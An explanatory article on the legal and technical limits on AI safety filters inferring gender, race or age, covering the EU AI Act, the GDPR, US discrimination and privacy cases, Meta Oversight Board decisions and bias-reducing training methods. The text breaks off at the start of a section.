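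The Commission excludes sorting by clothes or accessories, such as scarves and crosses, from the ban. The ban would therefore cover a filter that claimed to infer a woman's religion from her face, but not one that inferred it from her hijab. The hijab filter would still have to comply with Article 9 of the GDPR, which covers religious beliefs however a company infers them.

According to the Commission, a system that infers race from a voice is banned, but one that sorts people by skin or eye color is not. A company could presumably measure skin tone to check whether its filter works equally well on light and dark skin. But if the company used dark skin as a stand-in for "Black" and blocked pictures on that basis, it would struggle to argue that it wasn't inferring race.

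The Commission also reads the ban as covering only systems whose objective is to infer a listed characteristic. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* likewise treats a system's objective and design as central, but says it is unclear how the ban will apply to systems that enable similar outcomes without explicit inference. An age filter that underestimates the ages of one racial group would probably escape the ban, because nobody designed it to detect race. The two laws differ here, since a company's aim doesn't matter under Article 9.

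### Two exclusions that mention filters

The first exclusion covers a function that is "ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons." The Commission's examples include filters on social networks, meaning effects that let users alter their pictures rather than safety filters.

A safety filter inside an image generator might count as ancillary, because it has no use without the generator. A company that sells a detector as a separate product can't make that argument. A race label would also have to be strictly necessary. None of the content policies described earlier forbids a picture because of the race of the person in it, so an image service can work without race labels. The Commission rejects a similar argument for exempting a system that infers users' political views from their photographs to target political messages.

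The second exclusion covers the "labelling or filtering" of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as collections of images. A developer could rely on it to label training pictures by race and check that no group is missing. The Commission gives this kind of dataset balancing as a reason for the exclusion.

A company would have a weak argument that the exclusion for "filtering" covers checking uploads, though the word fits. A live filter makes decisions about people as they use a service, and the Commission's example of the harm behind the ban is a service denied "because somebody is considered to be of a certain race." An exclusion that allowed such denials would defeat the purpose of the ban.

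The GDPR allows a company to infer a person's race with their explicit consent, but the AI Act's ban has no such exception. The Future of Privacy Forum asks for official guidance, since the AI Act also provides that it doesn't affect the GDPR. The Commission considers that the ban further restricts what data protection law would allow. That seems the better reading, because an exception to one law doesn't normally excuse a breach of another. A company that relied on the woman's consent would still be taking a considerable risk.

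### New bans that call for filters

The 2026 amendments added bans on AI systems that create realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and on systems that create child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since December 2, 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

The provider of a general image generator can violate these bans even if nobody designed the generator for abuse. This happens when such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists content classification and filtering among the possible safeguards. EU law therefore gives companies a strong reason to run these filters, though it also restricts what the filters may infer.

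The first ban may even encourage developers to build filters that infer gender. One of the regulation's recitals, which explain the law but don't create duties by themselves, lists the intimate parts the ban is meant to cover, including "exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae." If "female" applies to all three nouns, a filter has to distinguish women from men, as Meta's nudity policy also requires, but if it applies only to "breasts," the ban covers anyone's nipples.

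A company could avoid having to decide whether a trans man's chest counts as female by blocking every edit that bares an identifiable person's chest without consent. It would then refuse some harmless edits to photos of men on beaches.

The hijab edits that The Guardian tested fall outside the first ban because they expose no intimate part. Pictures of invented adults also fall outside it because they show no identifiable person. But the ban on abuse material also covers fully synthetic images, so if the picture of the dancer is sexual, a filter must judge how old she looks, even though she has no rights under data protection law.

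### High-risk systems and notices

A system that uses biometric data to infer a characteristic on the GDPR's list, but isn't banned, is "high-risk" under the AI Act. Its provider will have to meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the amendments postponed them to December 2, 2027. (For AI built into regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028.)

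Few filters seem likely to be regulated but not banned. One possible example is a filter that infers ethnic origin from a face, because the GDPR lists "racial or ethnic origin" and the ban mentions only race. OpenAI's list of seven groups for testing image variety includes "Latino," which many people would call an ethnicity. A court might well refuse to treat race and ethnicity so differently, and a company would be unwise to rely on the distinction.

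It is less clear whether gender labels could make a filter high-risk. The annex to the AI Act refers to "sensitive or protected" characteristics, which could include gender because EU equality law protects people against discrimination by sex. But the Commission's guidelines connect these characteristics to the GDPR's list of special categories of data, which would exclude gender.

Categorizing people by gender or age can trigger a transparency duty. Since August 2, 2026, organizations that use a biometric categorization system have had to inform the people exposed to it. The act's definition covers categories of any kind, so a detector that sorts bodies into male and female may qualify unless the exclusion for ancillary functions applies. The company could inform the woman when she uploads her picture, but would have trouble reaching her brother. The separate duty to mark AI-generated content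 does not affect what a filter may infer.

### Using racial data to look for bias

To check whether its filter blocks harmless pictures more often when they show Black people, a company may need to record who is Black, which Article 9 normally forbids. Article 4a of the AI Act now offers a way to do this. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, it took effect with the other amendments on July 27, 2026.

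An earlier version of this permission covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it to providers and deployers of other AI systems, which probably include most safety filters. The processing must be strictly necessary to find or correct a bias that is likely to threaten health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The company must also meet these conditions:

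- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, wouldn't do the job effectively.
- It limits reuse of the data and protects them with strong security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorized people have access, and the company documents it.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
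- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data wouldn't have worked.

A company that suspects its nudity filter treats darker-skinned women differently should first consider a swap test on generated faces. If that works, the company cannot use Article 4a to collect real users' races. If the problem appears only in real photographs, perhaps because of lighting or camera quality, the company has a better argument for collecting that data.

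Article 4a's permission covers only finding and correcting bias, so a company can't use it to justify a race label in the live filter that decides whether to block the woman's portrait. The article also doesn't require companies to look for bias, so a company can choose not to.

In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended that processing special category data for bias audits remain limited to what is strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, the National Law Review reported. The final text keeps the "strictly necessary" test. Gender and age are not special category data, so a company doesn't need Article 4a to process them, and auditing a filter for gender bias is legally easier than auditing it for racial bias.

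### Face scans in Illinois

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 9. Among state laws, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 has caused companies the most trouble. It requires a company to inform a person in writing and get a written release before collecting a "biometric identifier," such as a scan of face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

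The act excludes photographs, demographic data and physical descriptions such as hair color from its definition of a biometric identifier. The label "woman" would therefore not be an identifier by itself, but a company might still break the law by scanning a face to produce that label.

Two federal rulings from June 2024 favor companies that scan images. In *Martell v. X Corp.*, a man who had uploaded a photograph of himself to Twitter sued over its use of PhotoDNA, software that turns a picture into a code and compares it with the codes of known abusive images. A trial court in Illinois dismissed the complaint because he hadn't alleged facts showing that the software scanned his face geometry. Software can use codes for whole pictures to match files without measuring anyone's face. The ruling helps companies that use filters to match known images, but it is much less relevant to classifiers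 that analyze faces to estimate age or gender.

*Zellmer v. Meta* is closer to that situation. Clayton Zellmer didn't use Facebook, but his friends uploaded photos of him, and Meta's software computed a "face signature" from each face to check whether it belonged to a user. A federal appeals court ruled for Meta because the act covers only data that can identify a person, and the signatures couldn't identify Zellmer.

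By that reasoning, a filter that converted the brother's face into numbers and guessed his gender from them would probably be lawful in Illinois if the numbers couldn't be used to identify him. The woman might have a stronger claim because the company knows whose account uploaded the picture, but she would still have to show that the face data could identify her. The appeals court sits in California, however, and its reading of the act doesn't bind Illinois state courts.

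### State laws on sensitive inferences

Some newer state privacy laws regulate inferences directly. Colorado's rules define "sensitive data inferences" as conclusions a company draws from personal data about matters such as a person's racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation. A company generally needs consent to make them. Neither Colorado's list nor the GDPR's includes gender or age.

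Maryland's list of sensitive data does include a person's status as transgender or nonbinary. A company there may collect or process sensitive data only if strictly necessary for a product or service the consumer requested. A classifier with the labels "man" and "woman" might not reveal that status, but adding a "nonbinary" label to make it more inclusive could bring its output under the stricter rule.

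Colorado has an exception that might cover a filter. A company may infer sensitive facts about people over 13 without consent if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer and the company deletes the data and the inference within 24 hours, shares them with nobody, and uses them only for the purpose it disclosed. A filter could delete a race label seconds after checking a portrait. It would be harder for the company to show that a woman who asked for a 1980s hairstyle in her portrait should have expected the filter to guess her race.

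## When unequal blocking is unlawful discrimination

A company can infer gender lawfully and still break the law by how its filter uses that inference. Even a filter that infers no demographic attributes may be unlawful if it blocks one group more often without good reason.

Direct discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or race. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, means applying one rule to everyone when it puts a group at a particular disadvantage and the company can't justify it. Consider two invented nudity filters:

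- Filter A blocks pictures labeled "female" above a score of 0.4 and all other pictures above 0.6.
- Filter B has no gender label and a single threshold, but it wrongly blocks 6% of harmless pictures of women and 2% of harmless pictures of men.

If a woman and her brother upload gym photographs that both score 0.5, Filter A blocks only hers, which is direct discrimination. Using Filter B might be indirect discrimination, depending on what justification its operator can give.

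### What each side has to show

Against Filter A, the woman would have to show that the label changed the result, and a swap test would be good evidence. In Europe she wouldn't have to show that anyone meant to disadvantage women. In 1990 Britain's highest court ruled on a council-run swimming pool that let people of pension age in free. Women then reached pension age at 60 and men at 65, so a man of 61 paid 75 pence while his wife, also 61, paid nothing. The court held that this was direct discrimination, whatever the council's motive, because pension age depended on sex.

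That case is also relevant to hidden inference. The law treats a feature that matches sex exactly much like sex itself, but wearing a bra or having long hair is only loosely correlated with sex. A filter that reacts to either is probably easier to challenge as indirect discrimination than as direct discrimination.

To challenge Filter B, the woman would have to identify the rule or practice that caused the blocking and show that it disadvantages women, which normally requires error rates by gender. The operator could then argue that it has a legitimate aim, such as keeping explicit pictures off a service, and that its filter is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Necessity would be the hardest part to show, because one of the classifiers in Leu and colleagues' audit had almost no gender gap on one set of photographs. The operator would have to explain why it couldn't use a similar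 classifier without missing much more nudity.

This defense is generally unavailable for direct discrimination by sex or race, but UK law allows it for age. The UK ban on age discrimination in services protects only adults, so a 16-year-old can't use the ban to complain about ChatGPT's teen version. A 25-year-old whom the software mistakes for a 16-year-old might have a claim, but OpenAI could try to justify its caution.

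### Does European equality law reach a filter?

The EU's *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2004) bans sex discrimination by anyone who offers goods or services to the public, but excludes "the content of media or advertising." In a talk on the directive, McColgan (2014) called its ambitions "modest" and noted that it takes its definition of services from the EU treaties. That definition normally requires someone to pay for the service. A ChatGPT subscription clearly qualifies, and a free account may too, because EU courts have accepted that the payment can come from advertisers.

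The media exclusion is harder to apply. A platform that removes a woman's photograph from a public feed could argue that it was making a decision about media content. A company that refuses to edit her portrait in a private chat has a weaker argument, because she wanted a service for her own picture. National law may also go further than the directive. Belgium's Gender Act, for example, does not exclude media content or advertising, according to vLex's *Goods and services (Directive 2004/113)*.

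A separate EU directive from 2000 bans discrimination based on race or ethnic origin in services and has no media exclusion. A user refused a service because of their sexual orientation or religion would have to rely on national law.

The UK's Equality Act 2010 covers all of these characteristics and applies to both free and paid services. But it exempts "content services," which include supplying material over a network and exercising editorial control over it. An AI company would probably argue that this exemption covers generating and filtering pictures.

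A user blocked by a filter may be able to claim discrimination without belonging to the group the filter disadvantages. In 2015 the EU's highest court allowed a Bulgarian shopkeeper who wasn't Roma to rely on the race directive. The electricity company had placed meters out of reach in her mostly Roma district, which disadvantaged her along with her neighbors. By similar reasoning, a man might be able to claim discrimination when a filter rejects pictures of his Black wife.

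### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates intermediary services, which transmit, host or search other people's material. It requires companies to explain and examine their moderation, but it doesn't create a right to equal error rates.

| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Apply restrictions with due regard for users' fundamental rights | All intermediary services |
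| Publish accuracy indicators and possible error rates for automated moderation | All except small companies |
| Give users reasons for each restriction | Hosting services, including platforms |
| Handle complaints, and not by automated means alone | Online platforms, except small ones |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to non-discrimination | Very large platforms and search engines |

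Services don't have to publish separate error rates for each sex or race. The largest services must publish them for each official EU language, which would show if a filter works badly in Greek, but not if it works badly in a dialect.

ChatGPT now belongs in the table's last row. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to receive that status (Hajdari, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). The additional duties begin in January 2027 (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, 2026).

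ChatGPT's DSA designation is based on its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is unclear how far the designation extends to ordinary chats. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. They also note that approved outside researchers will be able to request data on systemic risks, which could include error rates by group.

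But a search engine doesn't have the duties in the third and fourth rows. If ChatGPT refuses to edit a woman's portrait, the designation alone doesn't entitle her to reasons or a complaint procedure, but she is entitled to both if she posts the portrait on Instagram and Meta's filter removes it. An image generator that neither searches the web nor hosts what users share may fall outside the DSA altogether.

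### Two lawsuits against YouTube

The closest American cases concern YouTube's Restricted Mode, a setting that schools and others can turn on to hide videos an algorithm has tagged as unsuitable. LGBTQ+ creators sued Google in 2019 (*Divino*), and Black and Hispanic creators followed in 2020 (*Newman*). Both groups alleged that YouTube restricted their videos but not similar ones by other people, and both lost for several reasons.

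Their First Amendment claims failed because the amendment limits what the government may do. In an earlier case about Restricted Mode, a federal appeals court had held that hosting speech doesn't turn a private company into a "state actor," as the digital rights group EFF explains.

The *Newman* creators also relied on Section 1981, a federal law that bans racial discrimination in making contracts only when it is intentional. The judge noted that some of their restricted videos were still earning thousands of dollars from advertising, according to Law Street Media's *Court Dismisses YouTube Content Creators’ Race-Based Discrimination Suit*. If YouTube had wanted to hurt them because of their race, it would have had little reason to keep paying them.

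The creators got further with a contract claim. In 2021 YouTube added a statement to its guidelines that it applies them "to everyone equally," regardless of a creator's background. In *Newman v. Google LLC* (2023), a judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that this was an enforceable promise and that an algorithm could plausibly break it by discriminating. He dismissed the case because the creators had not plausibly alleged that the algorithm had discriminated against them.

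The creators' main evidence was a chart comparing 32 of their restricted videos with 58 unrestricted videos by supposedly white users. The judge called the chart "useless." Large corporations had posted 26 of the 58, and the creators counted those corporations as white. One pair compared a discussion of the casting of *The Little Mermaid* with a video of a man playing a holiday-themed video game. In another, both videos were makeup tutorials for looking like Donald Trump, but only the restricted one joked about the Ku Klux Klan.

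A few pairs were better evidence for the creators. The judge saw no obvious race-neutral difference between some boxing videos, or between the restricted and unrestricted tutorials on gory Halloween makeup. But the chart didn't show how YouTube treated the rest of those users' videos, so random mistakes could explain the difference in treatment. Several of the restrictions were also older than the promise. The creators cited alleged admissions of bias by YouTube staff in 2017, but the judge replied that four years is a very long time in machine learning.

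In *Divino*, the creators alleged that YouTube had restricted even a video about drinking tea. In 2022, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that they had stated a claim under California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which requires businesses to treat customers equally regardless of sex, race, sexual orientation and similar characteristics. However, the court found that Section 230, a federal law, barred the claim. The creators' last contract claim failed in July 2023 because they had sued two years before YouTube made the promise at issue.

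The law professor Eric Goldman argues in *Court Again Rejects Lawsuit Over YouTube’s Allegedly Discriminatory Content Moderation* (2022) that examples of inconsistent moderation shouldn't count as evidence of bias, because platforms moderate so much material that plaintiffs can always find some. He is right that selected examples can't measure bias. But plaintiffs usually get a company's internal data only after their case survives a motion to dismiss, so those with a real grievance may never obtain the error rates that would prove it.

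The contract rulings also give companies a reason to avoid making promises. Goldman (2023) remarks in *Court Finally Rejects “Discrimination” Lawsuit Against YouTube* that YouTube's lawyers should have removed the sentence about equal treatment.

### Section 230 and filters that use gender

Section 230 protects an online service from claims that treat the service as the publisher of information someone else provided. Federal courts in California read the law broadly. In *Divino Group LLC et al v. Google LLC et al* (2023), a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to reconsider her ruling that Section 230 covers decisions to remove, restrict or demonetize a video. She quoted an earlier decision that said any choice to exclude material others want to post is immune.

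State courts have been less lenient with companies whose algorithms use a protected characteristic. Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old woman, alleged that Facebook had kept life insurance ads from her because of her age and sex. One of the ads had gone only to men aged 30 to 49. In *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), the California Court of Appeal held that the Unruh Act covers only intentional discrimination, but that tools expressly relying on gender meet that test, even if the company's motive is profit. The court also rejected Facebook's Section 230 defense, because Facebook had required users to state their age and gender and then used the answers to decide who saw which ads.

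Filter A falls between these cases. Its decisions to block pictures are the kind Section 230 protected in *Divino*, but it also expressly uses gender, as Facebook's tools allegedly did. Goldman's *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?* criticizes the *Liapes* ruling for treating publishing content like retail sales, and a company defending Filter A would probably make the same argument. Filter B would be much safer legally in California, since unequal results alone don't violate the Unruh Act, though they can be evidence of intent.

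The District of Columbia's law goes further. The nonprofit Equal Rights Center alleges that Meta's algorithm steers for-profit colleges' advertisements toward Black users and public colleges' advertisements toward white users. In July 2025 the D.C. Superior Court allowed the lawsuit, *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, to proceed. According to Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, the judge accepted that the allegations, if proven, would amount to both disparate treatment and disparate impact. She also held that Section 230 covers only harms from other people's content, whereas the alleged harm came from Meta's own steering.

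| US law | Characteristics | Covers disparate impact? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1981 (federal) | Race | No |
| Unruh Act (California) | Sex, race, sexual orientation, age and others | No |
| Human Rights Act (D.C.) | Sex, race and others | Yes, according to the 2025 ruling |

The D.C. ruling decided only that the case could go ahead, and it concerned advertisements. A suit over Filter B would have to identify the filter as the specific practice that caused the gap, which seems possible if the error rates are known.

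A further problem is that people who appear in pictures but don't use the service may be unable to sue under the Unruh Act. In *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit rejected the party's Unruh claim that Gmail's spam filter had diverted its emails, because the party was neither a Gmail user nor a prospective one. The ruling isn't binding precedent, but by its reasoning a woman who had never used the service couldn't sue under the Act if her brother uploaded her photograph.

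None of these cases involved an AI company that blocked a picture its own model had drawn. Section 230 may not apply there, because the picture isn't entirely someone else's content. The company could then invoke the First Amendment, which protects private companies but doesn't restrict them. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that a web designer couldn't be forced to create messages she opposed, and Goldman suggests that this decision might also protect YouTube's editorial choices. That argument fits a company that deliberately refuses to draw propaganda better than one whose classifier blocks a gym photograph by mistake.

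### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed such rules from its regulations for organizations that receive federal money.

The order has a limited effect on safety filters because the main federal laws on disparate impact concern areas such as jobs and housing, not whether a chatbot will edit a picture. The federal law on public accommodations covers places such as hotels, restaurants and theaters, and it doesn't ban sex discrimination. A woman harmed by Filter B therefore had little federal protection even before the order.

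An executive order can't repeal a statute, and state and D.C. laws remain in force. But the order also directed the attorney general to look for grounds for federal law to override state disparate-impact rules. A successful override could remove the strongest American argument against Filter B without affecting the case against Filter A.

### Are separate thresholds a remedy or a violation?

Suppose the operator of Filter B discovers its gap and corrects it by blocking pictures of men above 0.5 and pictures of women only above 0.7. The filter now refuses a man whose picture scores 0.6 but not a woman whose picture has the same score. This may be direct discrimination against men, even though the operator made the change to reduce indirect discrimination against women.

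He would have considerable legal support. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that a car wash violated the Unruh Act by giving women discounts. In 1991 Congress banned employers from using different cutoff scores for different races or sexes on employment tests. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's highest court struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge women and men different premiums based on accurate statistics. By the same reasoning, a company may struggle to justify unequal thresholds even if they reflect real differences in risk.

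The company would reply that its classifier is miscalibrated, so a picture of a woman scoring 0.7 is only as likely to break the policy as a picture of a man scoring 0.5. EU law compares people in comparable situations, and on this view the man should be compared with a woman whose picture is equally likely to break the policy. An insurer uses sex to predict a customer's risk, whereas this company uses it to correct its own software's error.

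That argument is persuasive only if the company can prove the miscalibration. Otherwise, separate thresholds would treat equally risky pictures differently. UK law permits proportionate "positive action" to overcome a group's disadvantage, which might help a company there in either case. A US court would be more likely to focus on the man's 0.6 and on his picture being blocked because of the label "male".

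## Filters that do not infer attributes

The surest way to stop a filter from inferring gender is to give it a rule that doesn't depend on gender. A company could ban pictures of a given body part for everyone, allow them for everyone, or base the rule on whether any real person shown consented. If the rule is already neutral but the filter still treats groups differently, the company can change how it trains the filter.

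### Two bare-chested posts on Instagram

The best-known call for a neutral nudity rule is *Gender identity and nudity*, a January 2023 decision by Meta's Oversight Board about a US couple who identify as transgender and nonbinary. The couple posted two pictures in which one or both were bare-chested, with tape or hands over their nipples. The captions asked for donations toward one partner's top surgery, which creates a flatter chest. Meta removed both posts for sexual solicitation. After the Board took the cases, Meta admitted that this was a mistake.

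Three human reviews had cleared one of the posts before another reviewer removed it. If each reviewer has a 5% chance of wrongly removing a picture, a harmless picture reviewed four times has about a 19% chance of being removed. People whose pictures attract more complaints would therefore lose more harmless posts even under a neutral rule.

The Board also criticized Meta's ban on female nipples, although neither picture broke it. Reviewers had to judge a person's sex from the body, then their gender identity, and sometimes the extent of surgical scars. If the context was unclear and the person looked female, Meta told reviewers to "default to female nudity." This default put uncertain cases under the stricter rule, as did OpenAI's decision to label borderline faces "child."

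Meta's guidance could also ban a picture posted by a cisgender woman and allow the same picture from someone who identified as nonbinary. A filter that examined only the image couldn't apply that rule correctly, however well it classified bodies.

The Board asked Meta to set clear criteria that don't discriminate by sex or gender, after first studying how the change would affect people's rights. Some members wanted a fully gender-neutral rule. Others supported the principle but doubted that Meta could then stop people from sharing intimate pictures without consent, and some thought human rights law allowed rules that distinguish by sex or gender.

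Meta agreed to implement the recommendation only "in part," by reviewing its policy internally. It argued in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing A Photo* that allowing all nudity could seriously harm people's privacy and dignity, especially for women and for nonbinary and gender-nonconforming people. Meta still bans visible female nipples, but one version in its change log makes a different rule gender-neutral by replacing "female breasts" with "breasts" in the ban on secretly recorded videos that focus on them.

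### One nudity rule for everyone

A company could make Meta's rule gender-neutral by banning pictures of anyone's nipples. Suppose that, of 1,000 vacation photographs, 60 show shirtless men and two show topless women. Meta's current rule would block two, while a ban for everyone would block 62. Nobody would lose protection, but the filter would block many harmless pictures of swimmers and of fathers holding newborns.

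The company could instead allow everyone's nipples and ban only sexual activity. This would help women in communities where going bare-chested is normal. One post in the Oversight Board's *Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025) was a video of a bare-chested Himba man dancing in front of bare-chested Himba women. Meta removed it because of the women. The Board overturned that decision and asked Meta to publish an exception for Indigenous women that specialist staff would apply.

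That exception would add a judgment about ethnicity to the existing one about gender. To help reviewers find posts for the specialists, the Oversight Board suggested clues such as hashtags, location tags, body paint, jewelry and feathers. A filter that used these clues would be relying on proxies for an ethnic group. It might miss a Himba woman photographed without jewelry and select a festivalgoer covered in paint. A rule that allowed any bare chest in a nonsexual setting would avoid judging either gender or ethnicity.

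Someone would still have to decide which settings are sexual, and labelers' backgrounds can affect such decisions. Rewording the question may reduce this effect. In Rastogi and colleagues' study of generated images, the probability that a woman gave a higher harm rating than a man fell from 0.55 to 0.52 when raters judged how harmful others would find the image rather than how harmful they found it themselves. The corresponding probability for Black and white raters fell from 0.57 to 0.53. These ratings were of harm, so a company would have to test whether the same rewording reduces differences in judgments of sexual content.

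The strongest argument against allowing all nipples is that the current ban also removes topless pictures of women shared without their consent. Meta removes pictures that break its nudity rule whether or not anybody consented, so a victim doesn't have to find and report them. The Board cited surveys in which 90% of people whose intimate pictures were shared without consent were women. If Meta dropped the ban, these women would depend on its separate policy against such sharing.

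The Board also suggested warning screens and age limits as alternatives to removal. These would let adults see a harmless picture, but the platform has to know or estimate each viewer's age to enforce an age limit. An age limit does little to protect a woman whose former partner has posted her picture, since every adult could still see it.

### When the victim has to object

A 2026 case shows how Meta's separate policy can fail. In September 2025, an Instagram user posted an eight-second video of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Someone reported the video, saying it was AI-generated and impersonated a friend without her consent. According to the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, Meta left the video up but limited it to adults.

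Meta removes such a picture as nonconsensual only if there is evidence that the person didn't agree. It accepts a vengeful caption, a report from the person depicted, or confirmation from a source such as the police or the media. Meta told the Board it would have removed the video if the woman had reported it herself. She had already closed her account, and Meta didn't accept a friend's report as evidence.

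Meta applies the same standard to famous and private people, but journalists are much more likely to write about a fake of a famous actor. So a rule that never mentions gender can still leave a private woman with less protection than a celebrity. The Oversight Board proposed treating sexualized AI impersonation as nonconsensual by default and letting users choose trusted friends to report for them.

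In September 2026, Meta replied that the new default wasn't workable and could remove pictures that people had shared willingly. Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026) gives the example of someone posting an AI image of themselves in an affirming way. It also points to StopNCII.org, where people can create digital fingerprints of intimate pictures so that platforms can block matching copies. But a fingerprint of one fake won't usually match a newly generated fake.

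Those who want Meta to wait for reports and those who want it to presume that nobody consented both have a point. Suppose users post 1,000 sexualized AI pictures of real people, 800 of them without consent. If Meta waits for reports and victims report a quarter of the 800, it removes 200 pictures and leaves up 600 nonconsensual ones. If it presumes that nobody consented, it removes all 800, along with 200 that it should have allowed.

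Because a victim may not know that a fake exists, the Board's default seems better if people who did consent can quickly get their pictures restored. The default would also require Meta to recognize AI-generated pictures. When the user posted this video, Meta wasn't yet detecting the metadata that would identify AI-made videos at scale.

### Edits to pictures of real people

An image generator can block a picture before it exists, which is earlier than a social network can act. On January 14, 2026, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. DW reported that the block also applied to paying subscribers. The next day, The Washington Times (2026) noted that several reports suggested the block wasn't working yet.

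X's rule makes no exception for consent, but the EU's new ban on AI systems that create nonconsensual intimate images depends on whether the person shown consented. The table gives the likely result under each for a realistic picture.

| Request | X's rule | EU ban |
|---|---|---|
| Put a colleague in a bikini without her consent | Blocked | Not covered |
| Put the user herself in a bikini | Blocked | Not covered |
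| Undress a man without his consent | Blocked | Covered |
| Remove a woman's hijab without her consent | Allowed | Not covered |
| Draw an invented adult naked | Not covered | Not covered |

X's rule overblocks because it prevents a woman from trying on swimwear virtually. The European Union's ban specifically exempts try-on services if they expose no intimate parts or the person consents. But the EU ban doesn't protect a colleague depicted in a bikini, who may find the picture almost as humiliating as a nude one.

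Because the EU's list of intimate parts includes "exposed female breasts," a filter that enforces the ban may have to tell women's chests from men's. X's rule on "revealing clothing such as bikinis" doesn't require a filter to infer gender, but mostly women wear bikinis, so a filter trained on that phrase might block a woman in a bikini and allow a man in swimming trunks that cover less of his body.

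To reduce this risk, a company could measure how much an edit changes the picture. For example, it could compare the skin exposure ratio before and after the edit, and block any increase above 0.2 in a picture of a real person. This filter would block an edit that raised the ratio from 0.1 to 0.4, whether the person was a man or a woman, but would let a user brighten a photograph taken on a beach. The EU's ban is somewhat similar, since it doesn't cover edits to existing intimate pictures that leave the exposure and sexual activity unchanged.

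This test has flaws too. It would block a man's request to see himself without a shirt, and miss an edit that put a clothed woman in a sexual pose. It would also often miss the removal of a hijab, which exposes hair more than skin.

An exception for consent is also difficult to apply because a picture can't prove that anyone agreed to it. The relevant article of the AI Act, published online as *Prohibited AI Practices*, requires consent "for that generation or manipulation," so agreeing to be photographed is not enough. If the service asks the user to confirm that the person consented, an abuser can lie. If it asks for a selfie and matches it with the upload, it processes biometric data to identify someone, which may be more intrusive than guessing the person's gender. A company might reasonably accept the user's word for swimwear and refuse requests for nudity.

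### Why some rules still need age

A service that bans all sexual images, as Sora did, can block them without estimating age, but one that allows sexual images of adults must tell adults from children.

A filter that needs to estimate age can do so in fewer cases than OpenAI's early image filters did. The company could first check whether a picture might be sexual, and estimate age only if so. A mother could then edit her hair color in a photograph with her baby, because no filter would need to estimate the baby's age.

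Checking for sexual content first could prevent many errors. In the earlier example of 10,000 uploads, an age filter with Sora's error rates wrongly flagged about 250 of the 9,500 pictures of adults. If a check for sexual content passed on only 2% of those pictures, the age filter would run on 190 and wrongly flag about five. The real number might be higher, since sexual pictures may show more young adults than ordinary uploads do.

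The drawback is that the system catches an abusive picture only if both checks flag it. If the sexual content check caught 95% of sexual images of children and the age filter flagged 97.9% of those, the system would catch about 93%. The company should therefore set a low threshold for the first check, even if that means estimating more people's ages.

A biased first check would also affect whose age the system estimates. If a company used LAION's nudity classifier for the first check, it would send harmless pictures of women to the age filter far more often than harmless pictures of men, and the filter would mislabel more young women than young men as children.

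### Penalizing a swapped word

Training can't make a filter neutral if the rule it enforces treats groups differently. If a developer removed all information about gender from a filter that enforces Meta's ban on female nipples, the filter would have to either block men's chests too or allow women's. Training methods are more useful when the rule is neutral, such as a ban on threats, but the filter has learned to react to identity.

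One method, counterfactual logit pairing, makes the swap test part of training. It adds a penalty whenever the filter's score changes because someone has replaced one identity word with another:

total loss = labeling error + λ × average of |s(x) − s(x′)|

Here s(x) is the filter's logit for a sentence x, the raw score that the filter then converts into a probability. The sentence x′ is identical to x except for the identity word, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Training adjusts the filter to minimize the total loss.

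Suppose "My gay neighbor borrowed a ladder" gets a raw score of −1 and the version with "straight" gets −2.5. These scores correspond to probabilities of about 27% and 8% that the sentence is hateful. The raw scores differ by 1.5, so with λ at 0.1, this pair adds a penalty of 0.15. The filter can reduce the penalty by relying less on the word "gay."

The labeling error matters because a filter can give sentences equal scores that are all wrong. A filter that gave every sentence the same score would have no swap penalty, but it couldn't distinguish a threat from a recipe. If λ is too large, the filter may score sentences too similarly and miss more violations.

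Some swaps also change what a sentence means. "Jews control the banks" repeats an old antisemitic conspiracy theory, while "Lutherans control the banks" is merely odd. If training makes the filter score the two sentences alike, it will tend to miss the first or block the second.

Developers can avoid most of this by applying the penalty only to harmless sentences. But that wouldn't correct a model like Hy4 Preview, which missed more hateful sentences about women than otherwise identical sentences about other groups. To correct such a model, developers have to include pairs of insults that are equally hateful whichever group they name.

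The method needs a list of identity words, but no information about users. The list will always be incomplete, so a filter trained to ignore "Muslim" might still react to "Islam" or "mosque." Images are harder because the developer needs pairs of pictures that differ only in the person's apparent gender or race.

### Removing gender from a filter's internal numbers

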